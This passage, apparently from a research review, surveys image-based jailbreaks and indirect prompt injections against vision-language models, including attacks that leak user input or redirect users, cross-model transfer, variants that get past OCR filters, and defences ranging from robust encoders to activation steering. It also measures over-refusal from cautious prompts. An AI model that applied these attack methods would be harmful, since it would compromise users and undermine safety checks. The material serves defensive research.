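Shayegani and colleagues speculate that text targets fail because of the modality gap. In their account, an image that approaches a text target leaves the region where the embeddings of real pictures lie. The connector was trained only on real pictures, so the language model probably cannot interpret what it receives. The image may instead never get close enough to the target. In informal tests, Bailey and colleagues could not bring an image's embedding close enough to a text prompt's to have much effect on the model. Under either explanation, the 0.7% reflects a failure to convey the message to the language model, so it is not evidence that the model would have refused it. The lower scores of LLaMA-Adapter V2 are not good evidence of safety either, since that model understands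 images less well than LLaVA.

The optimisation in this attack mainly disguises the target image. The altered image and its target have almost the same embedding, so the undisguised target should jailbreak the model about as well, and a model that refuses the undisguised target should refuse the disguised one too. The attack gets past the safety training by splitting the request between a picture and a vague question, much as FigStep does. The attacker also has to know which encoder the model uses, and both models in the table are open.

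### When the user is the victim

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect injection a third party places instructions in content, such as a web page or an email attachment, that an innocent user's model reads. The risk grows when the model can act for the user, for example by sending messages. Bailey and colleagues designed images to attack such an assistant and tested them on LLaVA. Some images made the model direct the user to a website of the attacker's choice, with success rates of up to 100% on prompts not used in the optimisation. Others made it write a command that would email the user's input to the attacker, which worked 96% of the time even when the image had to stay close to an ordinary photograph. The website attack still succeeded 95% of the time when it altered only a fixed patch covering 7% of the image. This matters for assistants that read screenshots,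 because a website's owner controls only part of the screen. The researchers measured the text the model wrote and did not connect the model to a working email account.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues had already tried injection through images and sounds in 2023. According to Bailey and colleagues, that work made models repeat a chosen string but did not clearly show that the attack still works when the user's prompt changes. Shayegani and colleagues also used their embedding method for injection. When a user asked LLaVA for help with an everyday task, such as writing a cover letter, the model included the hidden content in its answer in 75% to 81% of attempts, depending on the kind of target. For LLaMA-Adapter V2, the range was 36% to 42%. The researchers attribute the difference partly to LLaVA being better at following instructions, which suggests that a more capable model can be easier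 to manipulate.

### Transfer fails between most models

Early tests of transfer gave mixed results. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, an image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic text that InstructBLIP produced from 34.2% to 57.5%. Both models use the language model Vicuna. On a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, an image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised the share only from 9.2% to 17.9%, while one optimised on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%. These results are for the best of four images in each pairing, and they measure toxic language rather than compliance with requests.

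Bailey and colleagues optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. The image made LLaVA output the chosen sentence 99.8% of the time and InstructBLIP 80.6%, but it never worked on a third model, BLIP-2. Counting only exact matches can miss a partial effect, and the loss on BLIP-2 did fall, from about 5 to between 3 and 4.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test on more than 40 open VLMs. They optimised images to make helpful answers to harmful requests more likely, and a judge model scored the resulting answers for being both harmful and helpful. Every image jailbroke the model it was optimised on, and safety training did not noticeably slow the optimisation. Almost none of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language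 model. An image optimised on eight varied models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as a single model required, but failed on every model outside the group.

The researchers then looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that started from identical parts.

- When the second model had seen additional training data, the image raised its score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model was about 87.5%.
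- When the second model was a later version of the attacked one, the effect faded with further training. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, against about 30% without an attack.
- When the developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, instead of training both together from the start, the image did not transfer at all.

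Images optimised against eight models closely related to the target did transfer strongly, except to the model with the separately trained connector. An attacker would rarely have eight models that similar to a commercial one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks largely failed, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks cannot exist.

### A geometric explanation

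These failures are surprising because optimised images often transfer between image classifiers, and optimised text often transfers between language models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representation generally transfer only if the models arrange their representations similarly.

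Two networks can compute the same function in different internal coordinates, and an attack that changes the input then transfers perfectly between them. In a simple case, the first network turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and outputs f(x) = w · φ(x). The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x changes both outputs by the same amount.

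Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the representation instead. The first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. For a given length, the most effective δ against the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. If Q is a random rotation, Qw points in a random direction, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to w. The average size of R is approximately √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, a common width for a language model, this comes to √(2/12,868) ≈ 0.012, so the transferred effect is on average about 1.2% of the original. It is also as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. The average shrinks only with the square root of H, but strong transfer becomes exponentially unlikely. By the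 paper's bound, the chance that even 10% of the effect survives in 4,096 dimensions is below 3 in a billion.

The proof may not apply to images, because pixels are an input. If two VLMs computed the same function of pixels and text, every image jailbreak would transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues argue that in VLMs built with a connector, image vectors act more like a disturbance of internal activity than like an input, because the language model learned from text. Each connector also arranges those vectors in its own way. This argument is an analogy that does not follow from the theorem, so it needs support from experiments.

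The researchers compared VLMs whose vectors have the same length and found that no two represented the same pictures similarly just after the connector. When they bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors entering the language model, the attacks transferred. Chatbot users cannot submit such vectors, but the result suggests that the encoder and connector hinder transfer. Optimised input vectors did not transfer between independently developed language models without vision, but they did transfer between fine-tuned versions of a single Llama 3 model, whose internal activations were nearly aligned. As a control, the researchers optimised text on pairs of VLMs. The text jailbroke some other models up to 100% of the time but failed completely on others.

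The account fits Schaeffer and colleagues' results well. It predicts that sharing an encoder or a language model would not help an attack transfer if the connectors differed, and they found that training the connector separately was enough to prevent transfer between otherwise matching models. But real networks differ by more than a random rotation, and the VLM experiments cover only models with a connector, not those trained on images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues also cite evidence that internal representations become more alike as models grow. If that holds for images, transfer could become easier.

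### Partial transfer in 2026

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an image, built using one small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, that had some effect on three commercial models.

| Model | ASR, no attack | ASR, optimised image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
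| Average | 20.0% | 32.3% |

The average of 32.3% is only about 12 points above the rate without an attack. The researchers had left out the most harmful requests, which helps explain why the models answered a fifth of the remaining ones without an attack. All three are small, inexpensive models that were already dated in 2026. The attack also changes the wording of the prompt, and the results on commercial models do not separate the effect of the wording from that of the image.

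The evidence from open models is stronger. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average ASR on five models other than the one attacked rose from 6.0% to 52.2%. For some of them, Cui and colleagues also tested the attack's text without its image. Adding the image raised the success rate from 0.4% to 35.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but by less than two points on LLaVA-1.6, where the text alone already reached 91.2%. The optimised images contained shapes resembling letters, and Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes transfer because many VLMs have learned to read. If so, the attack relies partly on the same kind of content as typographic jailbreaks.

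Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report higher rates on newer models: 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. They give no rate for plain typed requests on those two models, so it is unclear how much the images added. The rates are also averages that include topics such as financial and legal advice. On illegal activity, they were 20.6% for GPT-5.6 and 29.9% for Gemini. This also isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the method learns from the target models' responses to earlier attack images. An attacker could collect those responses through ordinary access, but a provider might notice the queries.

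The 2026 results are consistent with the earlier finding about standard attacks. When Cui and colleagues reran UMK, an older attack that optimises an image and a text together, it succeeded on AdvBench 70.0% of the time against the model it was built on but averaged 5.2% on the other five, slightly less than no attack at all. However, the 2026 results contradict the broader conclusion that an optimised image can work only on near-copies of the model it was built on. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.6 come from different developers, as do most of the other models in the test, and Gupta and colleagues had allowed that something other than aligned representations might make transfer possible. For commercial models, the best estimate of pure transfer is still a gain of about 12 points on three small models, and the prompt may account for some of that gain.

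## Defences: retraining, prompting, conversion to text, robust encoders and filters

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts defences by whether they act on the input, the encoder, the generating model or the output. Where a defence acts matters because the two families of attack work differently. An optimised image depends on precise pixel values, so disturbing the pixels may break the attack. A typographic jailbreak depends on the model reading legible text, which ordinary users also want it to do.

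### Retraining the model

If safety data contain too few images, developers can add more. VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues released in 2024, fine-tunes a VLM on a filtered safety dataset. According to Chen and colleagues, the VLGuard paper found that safety training was weaker for images than for text.

Retraining can in principle address any attack that developers can collect examples of, and it adds no computation when the model answers. But it can leave the model vulnerable to attacks missing from the training examples. After Zhou and colleagues trained a model on FigStep's format, shuffled images could still jailbreak it. Training on refusals alone may also teach a model to refuse any request in an attack's format, even a harmless one. A fair test therefore needs harmless pictures in the same format, such as one that reads "Ways to keep bread fresh".

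### Hardening the encoder

Developers can also train an encoder so that small pixel changes barely alter its embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues did this with CLIP in 2024. Call the original encoder φ₀, the new one φ, and a change to the picture x δ. The training objective is

min over φ of Σₓ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The inner maximum is the furthest an attacker can push a picture's embedding from its original position by changing each pixel by at most ε. The outer minimisation adjusts the encoder to make this distance small. Because training keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, developers can put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest.

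This should help against attacks that disguise one picture as another. If the altered beach photograph has to stay within ε of the original, its embedding should stay close to the original's. But the objective covers only changes up to ε, and an attacker who doesn't need the picture to look harmless can make larger ones. Training for robustness also usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures.

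The objective does not protect against a request printed legibly in an image. When δ is zero, it trains φ(x) to match φ₀(x), so the new encoder should represent printed words much as the old one did. Developers could try to make the encoder worse at reading, but the model would then be less useful for reading timetables and scanned letters.

### Warning the model in the prompt

AdaShield (Wang et al., 2024) places a safety prompt before the user's request. It targets attacks that put harmful content in the structure of an image, for example as printed instructions. The prompt is easy to add and doesn't require access to the model's weights.

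Gong and colleagues tested a prompt against FigStep that told the model to check the image for text and to decline if the text was harmful. On their set of 50 questions, the ASR fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5. Telling a model to look for harmful text therefore does not ensure that it will refuse, though AdaShield's prompts might do better.

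Cautious prompts can also suppress good answers. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three VLMs ordinary questions about pictures, using 2,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. They asked each question once with a plain instruction and once with an instruction to be safe and cautious and to abstain if the picture did not contain enough information. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the plain instruction, but under the cautious one it abstained on 32% of questions from VQA-v2, 28% from GQA and 56% from POPE. Abstention rose by 30 to 37 percentage points for Phi-3-Vision and by 3 to 13 for LLaVA-1.6.

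To test whether the models had stopped using the picture, the researchers measured the score of each answer's first word with the original picture and again with a heavily blurred copy. The picture still affected the score when the models abstained. When the researchers suppressed the direction in the activations that separated abstentions from answers, Qwen's abstentions on VQA-v2 fell from 32% to 9%, while correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%. Qwen could therefore have correctly answered most of the VQA-v2 questions on which it had abstained.

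The POPE result is less convincing. POPE asks whether an object is in the picture, and suppressing the direction raised correct answers from 41% to 68% but wrong ones from 3% to 33%, so the caution had evidently prevented many mistakes. The abstention count is also doubtful, because the researchers counted any reply containing "not visible" as an abstention. When asked in one example whether there is a car in the image, the model answers "No" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one, which may mean the same thing. The cautious instruction also concerned unclear evidence rather than harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't measure the side effects of a prompt like AdaShield's.

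### Turning the picture into text

ECSO (Gou et al., 2024) converts an unsafe image into text so that the refusals the language model learned from text can apply. It needs no retraining, but describing the image takes extra computation, and the description can lose details of colour or layout that the user asked about.

Gong and colleagues compared typed requests with requests printed in images, which roughly shows how well perfect conversion could work against FigStep. Typing all of the attack's words made it much less successful on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT4 but did not stop it. Conversion can work only as well as the model refuses harmful requests in text. It could even make some attacks stronger, since the riddles that Azulay and colleagues tested worked better as text.

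ECSO also did poorly against optimised images in tests reported in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). When the attacker could change the pixels without limit, the ASR on MiniGPT-4 was 37.3% under ECSO. One possible reason is that ECSO needs the VLM to describe the picture, and an image that manipulates the model's answers may also manipulate its description.

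### Altering the picture and comparing answers

Gong and colleagues also tried adding random noise to FigStep's images. The ASR fell from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT4 (two questions out of 50) and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM (three questions), and did not change on LLaVA. With the noise, each model also answered one or two fewer of 30 ordinary questions correctly. These differences are too small to measure either the benefit or the harm precisely. Noise strong enough to make the words unreadable would stop the attack, but it would also stop the model from reading text in harmless images.

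JailGuard makes several altered copies of an input, gets the model's answer to each, and flags the input as an attack if the answers diverge too much. If a user sends a bus timetable and asks when the last bus leaves, the answer should be the same for every slightly altered copy. An optimised image may work in some copies and fail in others, so the model would answer some and refuse others. But a harmful request printed in the image stays readable in every copy, so the answers may agree and the attack may go undetected. Generating several answers also multiplies the computation needed for each request.

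*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests JailGuard and its own method, CARE, which removes directions associated with unsafe behaviour from the model's activations. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for MM-SafetyBench, whose images show printed phrases and related scenes, and for images optimised to jailbreak the model with no limit on pixel changes.

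| Model and attack | No defence | JailGuard | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, MM-SafetyBench | 36.5% | 30.2% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, optimised images | 67.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, MM-SafetyBench | 36.3% | 20.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, optimised images | 75.1% | 14.5% | 10.3% |

JailGuard cut the attack success rate of optimised images by at least half but that of MM-SafetyBench by less than half, as its design would suggest. CARE did better on both, though it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, by 5.7%. These figures need some caution because the paper gives two different success rates, 45.7% and 22.0%, for LLaVA-OneVision without a defence on another benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also found JailGuard much weaker against optimised images, with attack success rates typically above 50%, though they used different models.

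### Steering the activations

Other methods push the model's activations towards refusal as it answers. If they push on every request, the model starts refusing harmless ones too. MARS, the re-centring method, avoids this by first checking whether an activation already points towards refusal. Zhu and colleagues' method, NullSteer, instead pushes only along directions that harmless requests hardly use. It changes an activation h to

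h′ = h + λ Δ P h

The researchers collect activations from harmless image-text pairs and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component. The matrix P keeps only the part of h that lies in those directions. The matrix Δ, fitted on malicious examples, turns that part into a push towards refusal, and λ sets its strength. If a request's activation lies entirely within the space that harmless requests occupy, Ph = 0 and the activation stays the same.

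With no limit on the pixel changes, the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 was 7.3% under NullSteer and 9.1% under ASTRA, an earlier steering method. In a test on Qwen2-VL with limited pixel changes, the rates were 4.6% and 5.0%, too close to show a meaningful advantage.

Zhu and colleagues present the zero change as a theoretical guarantee that the method preserves ordinary abilities, but it holds exactly only for harmless activations like those they collected. A new kind of harmless picture may produce activations with a component outside the space spanned by that collection. A large and varied enough set of harmless examples will also generally use every direction a little, leaving none on which P could act. NullSteer therefore lets P act on directions with near-zero use as well, so the change to a harmless request is small rather than zero. The researchers tested attacks using only optimised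 images, which they made in the same way as the images used to build the defence. These tests therefore provide little evidence of how NullSteer would handle a request printed in an image.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering directions on five models, at three layers in each. One direction was the average shift in activations caused by adding an image. Subtracting it at a middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised refusals of jailbreak prompts from 15.9% to 61.9%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left the rate at 15.9%, which is good evidence that the increase depends on the specific direction and doesn't come just from disturbing the activations.

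No method was best on every model. On Qwen2.5-VL, a typed instruction to ignore the image gave the best balance between refusals and ordinary ability, but it barely helped on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image direction did not transfer between the two models whose activations had the same length, so developers would have to calibrate it for each model family.

The measured benefit also depended heavily on how refusals were detected, and matching stock phrases can make a defence look more useful than it is. When the researchers used phrase matching, subtracting the image direction raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 percentage points across all models and layers. When a language model judged the answers, the average gain was only 8 points. The judge had already counted 81% to 95% of the undefended answers as refusals, which left little room for improvement.

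### Filtering the input and the output

A separate filter can check the image before the model answers. Gong and colleagues tested this on FigStep's images. A text reader detected the text in 89% of them, but Llama 2 marked only 40% of the extracted text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. The filter therefore failed mainly at judging the text. Some of these misses are understandable, because a filter for harmful text has little reason to flag FigStep's requests for expert advice.

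Chen and colleagues tested whether simple image statistics could identify the picture grids of the CS-DJ attack. They measured each tile's entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and compressed file size. Neither reliably distinguished attack tiles from harmless photographs of the same size. This is unsurprising because the attack uses ordinary-looking pictures, and it suggests that a filter has to analyse what the images mean.

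An output filter that reads only the answer does not have to decode the request. An attacker can put the request in print, symbols or optimised pixels, but the answer is useful to the attacker only if it contains the harmful information. The filter gives the same text the same score however the request arrived, so it should work against both families of attack, provided that the answer is in a form it can recognise.

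Azulay and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, a filter with 0.6 billion parameters. On answers to their symbol cipher, it flagged most of those that complied with the harmful request and few of the refusals. This is encouraging for such a small model, but refusals are easy to tell apart from harmful instructions. Harmless answers on sensitive subjects, such as chemistry homework or advice on securing a computer, would be a harder and more relevant test. Azulay and colleagues also tested the filter on only one of their attacks.

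Output filters also work better against jailbreaks than against indirect injections, because a reply that sends a user to an attacker's website may contain nothing that looks harmful. And they protect a system only while its operator keeps them switched on. Gong and colleagues point out that people who run an open model themselves can disable its guardrails.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time if attacks are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary requests. Out of 100,000 requests:

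- 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are correct. If the system refuses every flagged request, it blocks about 55 ordinary requests for each attack. For half of the alarms to be correct, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. Raising the share of attacks caught from 90% to 100% would barely help, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary requests.

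A 5% rate of false flags is realistic for current methods. MARS, for example, made five models refuse between 0.6% and 10.3% of safe images. Sending flagged requests to a second check instead of refusing them at once can reduce the harm. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 24% of the requests that both flagged would be attacks. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

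### Testing against attackers who know the defence

Researchers often test a defence by rerunning attacks designed before it existed. This shows whether the defence stops those inputs, but a real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack. The relevant risk is the highest success rate among all the attacks that an attacker could realistically find, and testing a few old attacks gives only a lower bound on it. A fair test therefore requires designing new attacks against the complete system, including the defence, and reporting the highest success rate.

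In Gong and colleagues' tests on GPT-4V, FigStep succeeded on only 34% of questions, even with ten attempts at each. OpenAI had said that it used a text-reading tool to look for harmful content in images, and a variant of FigStep designed to get past such a tool succeeded on 70% with five attempts. On GPT-4o, the variant raised the success rate from 48% to 62%. The researchers could not see inside OpenAI's system, so the variant may have worked partly for other reasons, but the 34% figure clearly understated the risk.

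Steering defences have a similar weakness. *SteerProbe* (2026) tested three of them by changing the wording or images of harmful requests while keeping the intent the same. Under each defence, some of these changes increased the share of harmful answers, even though the researchers had chosen the changes in advance and had not yet trained a system to select the most effective ones.
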